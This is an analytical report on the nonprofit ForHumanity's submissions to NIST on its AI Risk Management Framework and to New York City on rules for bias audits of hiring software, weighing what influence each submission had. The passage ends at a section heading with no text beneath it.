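# ForHumanity's submissions to AI regulators and standards bodies

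## What is ForHumanity, and what does it ask regulators for?

ForHumanity is a US nonprofit that wants outside auditors to examine AI systems roughly as accountants examine company accounts. Ryan Carrier, its executive director and board chair, founded it in 2016 after 25 years in finance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Ryan Carrier*, he had worked at Standard & Poor's and Macquarie Bank and then owned a hedge fund that used AI algorithms. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he recalled that the fund survived but never thrived. He also said that the direction of technology made him afraid for his two young sons, and that he started the charity with "no money and no plan".

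For its first years ForHumanity was more or less Carrier alone. He dates its growth from March 2020, when it had one member. By the time of AI Data Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, it had more than 2,200 in 98 countries. The members are volunteers, and the counts vary. *Comments of ForHumanity*, a letter to the US standards agency NIST by Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021), gives the number of contributors as over 400, over 450 and over 500 on different pages. The letter also calls the organisation "unfunded". Carrier has appealed to the public for donations on GoFundMe, and ForHumanity also licenses its work to other organisations.

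The volunteers turn legal texts into audit criteria, which are requirements written so that an auditor can answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant". When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a group began meeting for two hours a week to read it word by word and turn each obligation into criteria. Years later they were still doing this work, for three hours a week. Other groups do the same for privacy law in places such as California, Brazil, India and Bermuda. ForHumanity then submits the criteria to governments and regulators for approval.

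### The submissions

ForHumanity approaches authorities in four ways. It responds in writing to public calls for comment, as it did in 2021 when NIST was gathering ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. A year later, it commented on the second draft in *NIST AI RMF Draft #2 Feedback* (2022). Carrier also testifies in person. The transcript of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023) includes his short statement on the city's law about automated hiring tools.

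The other two routes are less public. ForHumanity sends data-protection regulators whole certification schemes, which are sets of criteria and procedures that accredited bodies could use to certify a company. It has been drafting these schemes since August 2020. Its members also advise the committees that write technical standards.

| Date | Kind | Addressee | Main request | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
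| 15 September 2021 | Written comment | NIST | Centre the AI RMF on risks to people and make it auditable | NIST's website: Carrier and colleagues |
| 14 September 2022 | Written comment | NIST | Tell users what risks remain in a system | NIST's website: ForHumanity |
| 23 January 2023 | Oral testimony | New York City | Adopt a stricter definition of auditor independence and cover more tools | City transcript: New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
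| By September 2021 | Certification scheme | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator | Approve a scheme under the UK's version of the GDPR, the EU privacy law | ForHumanity's own statement, in the 2021 letter |
| No date given | Certification scheme | European data-protection authorities | Approve a GDPR scheme for AI systems | ForHumanity's own statement, on its website |
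| By September 2022 | Standards work | JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | None stated; ForHumanity describes its role as technical advice on the AI Act | ForHumanity's own statement, in the 2022 comment |
| Before September 2021 | Not stated | The EU, the Federal Reserve and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination | Not stated | ForHumanity's own statement, in the 2021 letter |

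The recipients published the texts in the first three rows. For the rest, the table relies on ForHumanity's own statements. The evidence for the last row is especially weak, because Carrier only mentioned these bodies, along with the ICO, in one sentence about whom ForHumanity had already helped. ForHumanity may have responded to a joint call for comment on AI in finance that the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators issued in 2021. The FDIC, one of those regulators, lists the 49 comments it received in *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The list does not name ForHumanity, but several of the comments are joint letters, including one from 44 organisations and one from 23, and the list does not name all the signatories. ForHumanity may have signed one of them, or it may have written to the Federal Reserve directly or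 about something else.

### The case for outside audit

The 2021 letter contains the fullest version of the argument. Carrier and colleagues wrote that American technology companies have a culture of chasing quick gains, increasingly harm people, and believe they can manage their own risks. They argued that self-regulation has a poor record, and gave accounting before 1973 as an example. In that year the profession set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules US companies follow in reporting their finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, then required companies to publish accounts that outside auditors had checked against those rules. Carrier and colleagues argued that AI affects Americans' lives at least as much as financial reporting does, so it also needs common rules and outside audits.

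Congress first required audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, forty years before the creation of FASB, which now writes US accounting rules. On Pondering AI, Carrier got the order wrong, describing voluntary adoption in the mid-1970s followed by an SEC mandate. The actual history weakens the case for expecting voluntary AI audits to become law by themselves. But it supports ForHumanity on a different point, because it shows that a government can require audits while the rules are still immature.

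ForHumanity uses the word "audit" more strictly than most consultants do. Certified practitioners must carry out an audit on the public's behalf, using rules that neither they nor the company wrote. An assessment need not meet any of these conditions, so a company can hire whomever it likes, agree on the questions beforehand and keep the answers private.

*Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021), a guide to each party's duties, describes how an auditor works for the public. The auditor's contract has three parties: the auditor, the company, and the public or other intended users of the result. The auditor gives the company no feedback during the audit, returns a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, and is liable for wrongly declaring compliance. Advisers who prepare a company for its audit have an ordinary two-party contract with it. They can discuss problems with the client, their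 work stays private, and they are not liable if the client fails the audit.

A firm may both advise and audit, but never for the same client. Carrier's usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that advised Enron on moving risks and costs off its balance sheet and then audited the result. He compares this to grading your own homework. ForHumanity would also bar the auditor from taking any money from the company except a fair market fee for the audit. Carrier asked New York City to borrow its definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed.

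ForHumanity insists on yes-or-no criteria because auditors are liable for false assurances. An auditor cannot safely pass a company on a vague principle, so Carrier and colleagues expected any unclear rule to lead to a finding of non-compliance. By Carrier's count, ForHumanity has written more than 7,000 controls in this binary form. ForHumanity also believes these criteria separate it from the established standards bodies. In 2021 it considered none of the AI standards then available from the main international, European and British bodies to be relevant to its certification schemes, though its members sat on those bodies' committees.

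### Compulsory audits, optional rules

Carrier's guide supports the "creation and mandate" of AI audits. In the AI Data Analytics Network interview, he said more specifically that all high-risk AI systems should go through mandatory audits by independent third parties. ForHumanity wants governments to require these audits, but it does not ask them to make companies use its own criteria. Regulators may approve those criteria, and where they will not approve any rules, ForHumanity takes its own to the market and hopes that companies will adopt them.

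ForHumanity calls for compulsion much less strongly in the submissions themselves. NIST has no power to make companies follow the AI RMF, and Carrier and colleagues did not ask it to require audits in their 2021 letter. They thought that a comprehensive mandate might only come from the SEC or some equivalent, and predicted piecemeal lawmaking in the meantime. They asked NIST to add "auditable" to the qualities it wanted in the framework, and offered their own framework as a complement. In 2022 ForHumanity did call for "required disclosure" of residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures to reduce it, even though the guidance was voluntary. New York had already made audits of hiring software compulsory, so Carrier argued there that the law should cover more tools. ForHumanity does not ask for compulsion in its certification schemes, because certification under the GDPR is voluntary.

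### Does the accounting analogy hold?

Carrier concedes that the comparison with accounting is imperfect. In his guide he described accounting as a deep but narrow field in which someone trained in the 1970s would still find much of their knowledge useful. An AI auditor needs to know law, ethics and cybersecurity, and the technology changes so fast that he compared it to overhauling the tax code every few years. He proposes teams of specialists, continual retraining and criteria that ForHumanity keeps revising. This addresses the pace of change but assumes that experts agree, at any given moment, on what to measure.

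People who audit algorithms have disputed this. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) collects comments on the first draft of the city's hiring rules. In it, Parity, a company that audits AI models, warned that the definition of a good match between candidate and job varies by employer and by auditor, so a vendor could obtain a clean audit of a biased tool. One of its examples was a tool that treats applicants for nursing jobs fairly but discriminates among engineers, which may pass an audit that pools the two groups.

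Jiahao Chen, who owns another auditing business, urged the city not to write any single metric or pass mark into its rules. One pass mark US employers already know is the four-fifths rule, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Chen said the 80% figure was a compromise, reached at a 1971 meeting of a California commission, between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

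These comments do not refute the analogy. If auditors define bias differently, that is a reason to have common rules. HireVue, which sells hiring software, asked in the same consultation for clearly defined criteria like those in finance. But a binary rule is only as good as the agreement behind it. If it is written too early, every auditor will give the same confident answer to what may be the wrong question.

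Chen's second concern was that the company pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. He noted that financial auditing has had the same problem for decades, and recommended that the city employ its own auditors to check the others. ForHumanity bars auditors from auditing companies they have advised, which removes the conflict created by consulting fees but not the one created by the audit fee. To address the remaining conflict, ForHumanity relies on the auditor's liability and on accreditation, the official confirmation that an auditing body is competent and impartial.

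In Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity replied that the Enron case is an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an audit that missed a fraud also looks uneventful until somebody else finds the fraud.

Ethical questions seem poorly suited to yes-or-no answers, so Carrier would have auditors check how a company decides them. On Pondering AI, he gave the example of a model whose behaviour drifts away from the purpose for which a customer bought it. No law sets how much drift is too much. He would leave the limit to a trained ethics committee inside the company, which would apply the company's own moral code within the law. The auditor can then check, yes or no, whether the committee exists, made the decision and documented it. Because these checks cover only procedure, two companies could set very different limits and both pass,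 and the certificate would be little help to a person harmed by the more lenient one.

The criteria also leave some things to judgement. The 2021 letter lists "contextually sufficient accuracy" among the things a company must show before launch, and someone has to decide what is sufficient. Carrier has said that the work involves many grey areas.

### ForHumanity's own stake

ForHumanity has a stake in what it recommends. It writes criteria, trains and certifies individual auditors, and licenses the criteria to the firms that use them. Its conditions for a proper audit include certified practitioners and third-party rules, both of which it supplies. Any law requiring such audits would enlarge the market for its work, even if the law never mentioned ForHumanity.

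Carrier anticipates part of this objection in his guide, noting that ForHumanity is a charity, stays independent of both auditors and advisers, and licenses its criteria to every qualified organisation. It also submits to the authority of governments, whose accreditation services would review it regularly. ForHumanity stresses that its drafting process is open, and Carrier contrasted that openness with the origins of FASB, which came out of a committee of seven white men trying to keep accounting rules in the profession's hands.

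This is a fair answer to the suspicion that industry controls the criteria, but a weaker one to the suspicion that ForHumanity favours a system that gives it a permanent place. ForHumanity is also less independent of auditors in practice than it is formally, since Shea Brown, who runs the auditing company BABL AI, co-wrote the taxonomy of AI audits that ForHumanity's model draws on. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a regulator should read them as coming from a prospective supplier as well as a civil-society group.

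### How to tell whether a submission mattered

Governments that ask for comments on AI seldom show that they used them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three consultations: one by a US agency on AI models whose weights anyone can download (326 responses), one on Colombia's national AI roadmap (73 responses), and one on responsible AI in Australia (510 responses).

The US agency said it had listened but did not show how the comments shaped its report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact, although the ministry insisted it had incorporated relevant contributions. Australia did best, publishing a response that linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno declined to call any of the three governments responsive.

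Three consultations are a small sample, and none of them concerned NIST's framework or a technical standard. The method also relies on what governments chose to document, so it would miss an official who took a commenter's advice without recording it. Still, it is sensible to start by assuming that any one comment changed nothing, and a resemblance between the request and the result is not enough evidence to conclude otherwise.

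Four checks help show whether a request from ForHumanity influenced an authority's text. The first and simplest is timing. The authority must have received the request before it settled the text, and the relevant passage should have changed afterwards. The second is similar wording, which counts for more when the wording is unusual, since almost everyone who writes to a regulator about AI asks for transparency and accountability. The third is whether the authority names ForHumanity or answers its specific point, which is the best evidence but also the rarest. The fourth is whether others asked for the same thing. If they did, ForHumanity can claim at most a share of the credit, and that share is hard to work out when the others are its collaborators. At the New York hearing, for example, Brown spoke immediately after Carrier and told the city that he agreed with him about the scope of the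 law.

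## What did ForHumanity tell NIST, and what did NIST adopt?

NIST turned down most of the requests in ForHumanity's letters of 2021 and 2022, and the final framework requires no audits. But its text on residual risk repeats whole phrases from the second letter.

### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency consulted the public through a formal request for information, a concept paper, two drafts, three workshops and many smaller meetings. NIST issued the request for information in 2021, the concept paper that December and the first draft in March 2022. It released the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 18 August, with comments due by 29 September. ForHumanity commented on it on 14 September. NIST released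 version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

The working part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks. Each function has numbered outcomes for organisations to aim at. The August draft had 60, and the final version, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has 72. With so many additions, some were bound to cover subjects ForHumanity had raised, so a new outcome on one of those subjects is weak evidence that ForHumanity influenced NIST.

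### The 2021 letter

ForHumanity's main request in 2021 was that NIST stop looking at risk only from the company's side. Carrier and colleagues wanted an "omni-directional" view, in which a company would count damage not only to its employees and shareholders but also to users, "unwitting participants", communities, markets and nature.

NIST did take this wider view. Its August 2022 draft and version 1.0 both count harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. ForHumanity can't take much credit for this, because NIST had already asked in its request for information how developers could reduce the risk of harm to "individuals, groups, and society". Carrier and colleagues also pointed NIST to principles that the EU, the OECD and the Alan Turing Institute had published in 2019, all of which dealt with effects on people, society and the environment.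 In 2022 ForHumanity still complained that the draft's governance process centred on the business and not on the people affected.

Carrier and colleagues also wanted to add six attributes to NIST's description of what the framework should be: human-centric, ethical, actionable, operational, auditable and certain. The August draft lists ten attributes, and "auditable" is not among them. The list does include "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", which conflicts with auditability because an auditor can't easily give a yes-or-no verdict on guidance whose users choose which parts to follow.

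In the letter, ForHumanity offered its own certification rules as a model for governance. The rules require three committees, for algorithmic risk, ethics and children's data, each reporting to the chief executive. The board must endorse the committees and is culpable for systemic failure. Carrier and colleagues argued that a rule addressed only to "the organization" lets people shift blame and leaves a system's builders to judge their own work.

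NIST named no such committees in its Core. Under the August draft, executives would consider decisions about AI risk "to be their responsibility". ForHumanity then complained that top executives and boards were not accountable enough, and in version 1.0 executive leadership "takes responsibility" for those decisions. The new wording is firmer, but NIST might have made the change without ForHumanity's comment.

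ForHumanity was also developing a test for AI systems that spread very fast. It would track measures such as a system's market penetration and how much authority people attribute to it, and would trigger a new risk assessment when a measure passed a set threshold. The letter gave large language models and facial recognition as examples, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. NIST's Core has no such automatic trigger, and organisations decide how often to review their risk management.

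### The 2022 letter

ForHumanity's reply to the second draft contains two main criticisms, a proposed change of vocabulary and eighteen shorter comments.

ForHumanity called requiring disclosure of residual risk "the most critical adjustment NIST could make". Users could then judge whether a system's benefits outweighed those risks. ForHumanity compared this to how makers of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration promote the benefits but also disclose the known side effects. It also cited the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which would have required providers of high-risk systems to tell users about residual risks.

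Neither comparison quite fits. Drug makers learn about side effects from clinical trials, whereas NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to measure AI risks. A patient who reads about the side effects can also refuse the drug, but a job applicant usually isn't the user of the software that ranks applicants and may have no way to refuse it. The European precedent has the same problem, because the "user" in the Commission's proposal was whoever operated the system professionally, such as the employer. ForHumanity also argued that a company that has to list its remaining risks must first work out what they are, and this reason for disclosure avoids the problem.

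ForHumanity's other main criticism concerned what it calls "ethical choice". People who build AI systems constantly make decisions on which reasonable people differ, such as how accurate a system must be or whose data should represent the public. ForHumanity wrote that these decisions often fall to designers and data scientists who have no training in ethics and sometimes don't realise they are making them. It asked NIST to recognise "Ethical Risk" and to recommend that objective experts manage it. One of its examples was the new British and Californian rules on children's data, which raise ethical questions about interface design.

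ForHumanity also asked NIST to adopt the terms risk identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. It warned that companies already using ISO 31000, or the COSO framework for company-wide risk, would struggle to fit NIST's terms into their procedures. The change would also have brought NIST closer to ForHumanity's own risk framework, which uses the ISO terms. The letter invited NIST to "adopt and adapt" that framework.

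Here is how the main requests from both letters fared:

| Request | August 2022 draft | AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count risks to people, society and the environment (2021) | Counts all three | Counts all three | In the text, but NIST was already asking about people and society |
| Make the framework auditable (2021) | Not among the ten attributes | No audit requirement | Not adopted |
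| Put responsibility on boards and named committees (2021) | Executives consider risk decisions their responsibility | Executives take responsibility; no named committees | Slightly firmer wording |
| Disclose residual risk to users (2022) | No mention of residual risk | Organisations document residual risk | Partly adopted, in ForHumanity's words |
| Use ISO 31000 terms for the process (2022) | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | The same four | Not adopted |
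| Recognise ethical risk and have experts manage it (2022) | No such category | No such category; new advice on value trade-offs | Mostly not adopted |
| Separate risk appetite from risk tolerance (2022) | Tolerance means "readiness or appetite" to bear risk | Tolerance means "readiness" to bear risk | NIST dropped "appetite" and did not define it separately |
| Set up an incident reporting system (2022) | Incident identification and response | Adds ways to report problems and a duty to communicate incidents | Partly adopted, in different words |
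| Monitor systems after release (2022) | Already an outcome | Slightly expanded | Mostly there already |
| Correct the comparison with the EU AI Act (2022) | Comparison table | No table | NIST removed it |

### Residual risk

The word "residual" appears nowhere in the August draft, and the first group of outcomes under Manage stops at 1.3. In version 1.0 NIST added an outcome numbered MANAGE 1.4, which asks organisations to document residual risk. It also added two sentences on the subject to its discussion of how to prioritise risks. These passages are short, and much of their wording is ForHumanity's:

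| Place in AI RMF 1.0 | ForHumanity, September 2022 | NIST, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1.4 | "defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks" | "defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks" |
| MANAGE 1.4 | "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users" | "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users" |
| Risk prioritisation | "directly impacts End Users" | "directly impacts end users" |
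| Risk prioritisation | "potential negative impacts of interacting with the system" | "potential negative impacts of interacting with the system" |
| Risk prioritisation | "fully considered the risks of deploying the product" | "fully consider the risks of deploying the AI product" |

Five matches in three sentences are very unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly because one contains the unusual phrase "downstream acquirers". The timing also fits, since the phrases were not in the draft and appeared in the final version after ForHumanity's letter arrived.

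NIST's use of two definitions of residual risk also suggests that it borrowed ForHumanity's text. Its discussion of prioritisation uses the definition in an ISO vocabulary guide, which is the risk that remains after treatment. MANAGE 1.4 uses ForHumanity's "sum of all unmitigated risks", which isn't quite the same. Suppose a filter blocks nine out of ten harmful answers from a chatbot. The tenth is clearly residual risk under the ISO definition, but under ForHumanity's, a company could argue that it has mitigated the risk and leave it off the list. Someone drafting both passages from scratch would probably have used one definition. NIST seems to have replaced ForHumanity's definition in only one of the two places.

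NIST doesn't credit ForHumanity for the wording. In its account of the drafting, NIST thanks no commenter by name and mentions the public comments only as a group. The simplest explanation is that someone at NIST used ForHumanity's letter while drafting. But another commenter may have sent in the same sentences, since ForHumanity had more than 1,100 members by then and any of them could have written separately. ForHumanity and NIST may also have both drawn on an earlier text.

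However, NIST did not adopt ForHumanity's request that companies disclose residual risks. In MANAGE 1.4, NIST only asks companies to document these risks, which they can do in an internal file that no user ever sees. NIST still says in its discussion of prioritisation that documenting residual risks "will inform end users" about them, but that is only true if users see the document. The claim made sense in ForHumanity's letter, where the subject was disclosure.

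NIST gave no reason for the change. It may have thought a disclosure rule was too prescriptive for a voluntary framework. Version 1.0 also advises organisations to weigh transparency against protecting proprietary information. But ForHumanity had already exempted trade secrets from a related request to disclose risk controls in critical areas.

NIST went further than ForHumanity's passage on residual risk in two ways. Its discussion of prioritisation includes residual risk to "affected individuals and communities" as well as to users, which would cover the job applicant. In MEASURE 2.6, an expanded outcome on safety, NIST also asks organisations to show that a system's residual risk doesn't exceed their risk tolerance. Organisations set that tolerance themselves where no law or industry rule does, so MEASURE 2.6 mainly limits those that choose to limit themselves.

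### The shorter comments

ForHumanity's other comments on the draft were less accurate. It wrote that NIST did not mention risk appetite, but the word "appetite" appears twice in the August draft. Its underlying complaint was sound, though. ForHumanity wanted organisations to decide their risk appetite first, which is roughly how much risk they are willing to take on in general, and then set a measurable tolerance. The draft conflated the two by defining tolerance as "readiness or appetite". NIST cut "appetite" from that definition and replaced "risk appetite" with "risk tolerance" in its introduction to Govern. These edits removed the confusion, but they also removed the concept that ForHumanity wanted organisations to start from.

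ForHumanity also wrote, incorrectly, that NIST's draft didn't mention monitoring systems after their release. MANAGE 4.1 in the draft already included post-deployment monitoring plans, with ways to collect user feedback, appeal decisions, respond to incidents and retire a system. Version 1.0 adds recovery to that list, and adds a separate outcome on monitoring how a system behaves in production. ForHumanity had also asked for a "black box" in every autonomous system so that investigators could review events later, but NIST's Core has nothing similar.

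NIST came closer to meeting ForHumanity's request on incidents, which was for a structured reporting system and a way to handle complaints from whistle-blowers. In version 1.0, NIST added an outcome on letting users and affected communities report problems and appeal results (MEASURE 3.3), and another on telling those communities about incidents and errors (MANAGE 4.3). Neither uses ForHumanity's term, "Adverse Incident Reporting System", or mentions whistle-blowers. ForHumanity may have helped prompt these additions, but the wording gives no reason to credit it over anyone else.

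Version 1.0 adds that trade-offs between qualities such as privacy and accuracy depend on values, and that organisations should resolve them in a transparent and justifiable way. The new text covers part of the problem ForHumanity described with ethical choice, but it doesn't specify who should make the decision, which was ForHumanity's main concern.

NIST kept its four functions instead of adopting the ISO 31000 steps, although it had already borrowed its definition of risk management from that standard. It also kept the OECD's classification of AI systems, which ForHumanity thought too imprecise for assessing risk. NIST kept the label "privacy-enhanced" as well, although ForHumanity wanted systems to assure privacy, not merely enhance it. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade wrote in his notes on NIST's draft that the label sounded like a marketing slogan.

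### Audits

On audits, ForHumanity's main cause, NIST moved slightly away from what the group wanted. The August draft said that organisations often assess deployed systems through "ongoing audits or monitoring", which NIST changed to "ongoing testing or monitoring" in version 1.0. The draft also said that independent review improves testing, but the final version says only that it can. These losses are small, since NIST was probably using "audit" in a looser sense than ForHumanity does.

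MEASURE 1.3 is the closest the framework comes to an outside check. In both versions, it provides for regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who didn't develop the system, or both. A company can satisfy it with employees from another team, who would fail ForHumanity's test of independence. It also includes consulting outside experts and affected communities, which NIST qualified in version 1.0 with "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

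In 2021, Carrier and colleagues told NIST that its approach covered only the first two of three lines of defence against risk. The first line is the staff who run a system, the second is the legal and compliance departments, and the third is independent auditors. Version 1.0 of NIST's framework leaves independent auditing optional.

NIST could have recommended outside audits for the riskiest systems, even though voluntary guidance was never likely to include a binding audit requirement.

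Like ForHumanity, McClean noticed how little auditors featured in the draft. In his notes, he asked whether there was a role for auditors, risk managers and others without "hands-on involvement". He was asking where oversight belonged, and did not ask for independent testing.

### The framework since 2023

Version 1.0 is still in force, but in August 2026 NIST described a revision as still in progress. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction doesn't cover residual risk. It could affect the outcomes on workforce diversity and perhaps those on environmental impact, which ForHumanity wanted companies to count.

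NIST has meanwhile added to the framework. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a July 2024 guide to generative AI and an April 2026 plan for a guide on critical infrastructure.

Other recent NIST work comes closer to what ForHumanity wanted in 2022. In July 2026 NIST asked for comments on templates for public-facing AI documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Such documentation is closer to disclosure than anything in MANAGE 1.4. In November NIST published a report on handling AI incidents, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The bulletin announcing the report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists sharing incident information as an area for future work ("SI" is NIST's abbreviation there for "super intelligence"). Both projects began years after ForHumanity's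 letters, and the bulletin attributes the incident report to a federal directive, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

It is unclear whether ForHumanity has written to NIST again since 2022. It is also unclear whether it took part in the 2023 inquiry into AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, or influenced the NTIA's 2024 report. Both of its letters to NIST predate that inquiry, so they don't show whether it did either.

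## Did ForHumanity change New York City's rule on who may audit hiring software?

ForHumanity probably changed the rule a little. In late 2022 the city stopped employers and software vendors from using their own staff as auditors, a change ForHumanity wanted. But other people had pressed for it at a better time, and the city did not adopt ForHumanity's proposed ban on auditors doing other paid work for the same client. ForHumanity also lost the argument over which tools the law covers, which turned out to matter more.

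### What the law requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

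The audit consists mostly of calculating an impact ratio for each racial group and each sex. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the most selected group. In an example from the December 2022 version of DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84.

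The auditor then repeats the calculation for combinations of sex and race, where the groups can be very small. In the same example, the tool picks 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, just under the four-fifths mark. If it had picked one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

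Independence matters even though the calculation is simple, because somebody has to choose the data. An auditor employed by the vendor could do every division correctly and still make the tool look better by picking a favorable set of past applicants.

### From in-house auditors to outsiders

The law calls for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but doesn't define "independent". ForHumanity raised this in an undated letter, which appears among letters from May and June 2022 in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2022).

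In the letter, Carrier proposed ForHumanity's usual test, under which the auditor earns only the audit fee and may not also advise the client within 12 months. Shea Brown's company, BABL AI, whose auditors hold ForHumanity certification, asked on 3 June whether a company's internal auditors would count as independent, and whether the city would restrict other payments to auditors as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. The day before, the law firm Beckage had asked whether a separate department of the employer would qualify.

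The city's first draft of the rule suited the companies. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), released in September, defined an independent auditor as anyone "not involved in using or developing" the tool. This allowed employers and vendors to use their own staff from other teams, and in one of the draft's examples the vendor conducts the audit itself. The draft shows no sign that ForHumanity's letter influenced it.

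In December DCWP replaced this definition. An auditor now had to be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues" in the audit. The new text disqualified anyone who:

- had ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- had an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit;
- had a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

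The city adopted its final rule in April 2023 and began enforcing it that July. The final rule kept all three disqualifications.

| Possible auditor | September 2022 draft | December 2022 revision and final rule | ForHumanity's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's staff who neither built nor use the tool | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Vendor's staff from outside the development team | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
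| Outside firm that helped develop the tool | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Outside firm that owns shares in the vendor | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Outside firm that sells the employer unrelated consulting | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |

### Who persuaded the city?

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) said that comments on the September draft had led to the changes, but it named no commenter. ForHumanity's letter can't be one of those comments, because it came before the draft. None of the 20 online comments that DCWP posted that autumn is from ForHumanity, but the list is incomplete, since at least two organisations that wrote to the city in October are missing from it. ForHumanity may also have spoken at the hearing on 4 November, which more than 275 people attended, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2022).

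An online comment by Mike Fetzer on 18 October matches the revision most closely. He quoted the draft's two examples and noted that they seemed to let a vendor or an employer conduct its own audit. He wrote that the city should say so if it wanted the auditor to be a separate legal entity. In December, DCWP rewrote both examples so that the company gives its data to an independent auditor.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, also has a better claim than ForHumanity to have influenced the rule, based on timing. CDT wrote to the city on 24 October (CDT, 2022), and in January it told DCWP that the new definition reflected some of its recommendations.

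The wording of the revision is better evidence for ForHumanity. The phrase about "objective and impartial judgment" and the tests for employment and financial interests come almost unchanged from the SEC's rule on auditor independence, Rule 2-01. DCWP evidently used financial auditing as a model, and ForHumanity and BABL AI had both pointed the city to that model six months earlier. But a commenter in the autumn may have done the same, and a city lawyer who needed a definition of auditor independence could easily have found the SEC's without help. ForHumanity can claim at most part of the credit, which it would have to share with BABL AI.

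### The Sarbanes-Oxley standard

Carrier welcomed the revision when he testified on 23 January 2023, but said it didn't go "quite far enough", according to the transcript from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). He asked the city to adopt the definition used under Sarbanes-Oxley by the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. In a written comment the same day, published in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), he warned that departing from tried definitions would open the law to challenge, and he called the city's definition "at odds with" those standards. That overstated the conflict, since the city had just copied part of the SEC's rule.

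The city had left out mainly the limits on an auditor's other business. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from providing certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and management work. The company's audit committee must approve other services in advance, and the lead audit partner must step aside after five years. The SEC also forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, and asks whether a reasonable investor would consider the auditor impartial.

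For hiring software, similar limits would stop a firm from selling an employer advice on its hiring systems and then auditing one of them. They would also prohibit paying the auditor a bonus for a good impact ratio. Under the city's rule, a consulting firm can probably audit its own client if it wasn't involved with the tool and has no financial interest in the company. An opponent could argue that large consulting fees make a firm incapable of impartial judgement, but that isn't written in the rule.

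ForHumanity's own standard is stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it cites. The Act lets accounting firms sell some other services, such as tax services, to companies they audit if the audit committee agrees, but ForHumanity's 2022 letter said it allows an auditor no pay beyond the audit fee. So even if the city had copied the Act, as Carrier asked, it would not have adopted ForHumanity's definition. The EU's Digital Services Act, also on Carrier's list, is closer to that definition because it bars auditors of large online platforms from selling them related services for a year before and after the audit.

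The accounting standard also relies on institutions that New York lacked. Nobody inspects the auditors of hiring software as the PCAOB inspects accountants, and a small employer has no audit committee. ForHumanity had offered in 2022 to fill much of this gap with a certification scheme it was drafting, called the NYC AEDT Bias Audit. Under its proposal, the City Council would approve the scheme, and ForHumanity would police the auditors' independence at no cost to the city and earn its usual licence fees from audit firms.

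The city did not accept the offer. Its rules do not require auditors to have any training, licence or certificate, so any outsider who meets the independence test can conduct a bias audit.

### The case for in-house auditors

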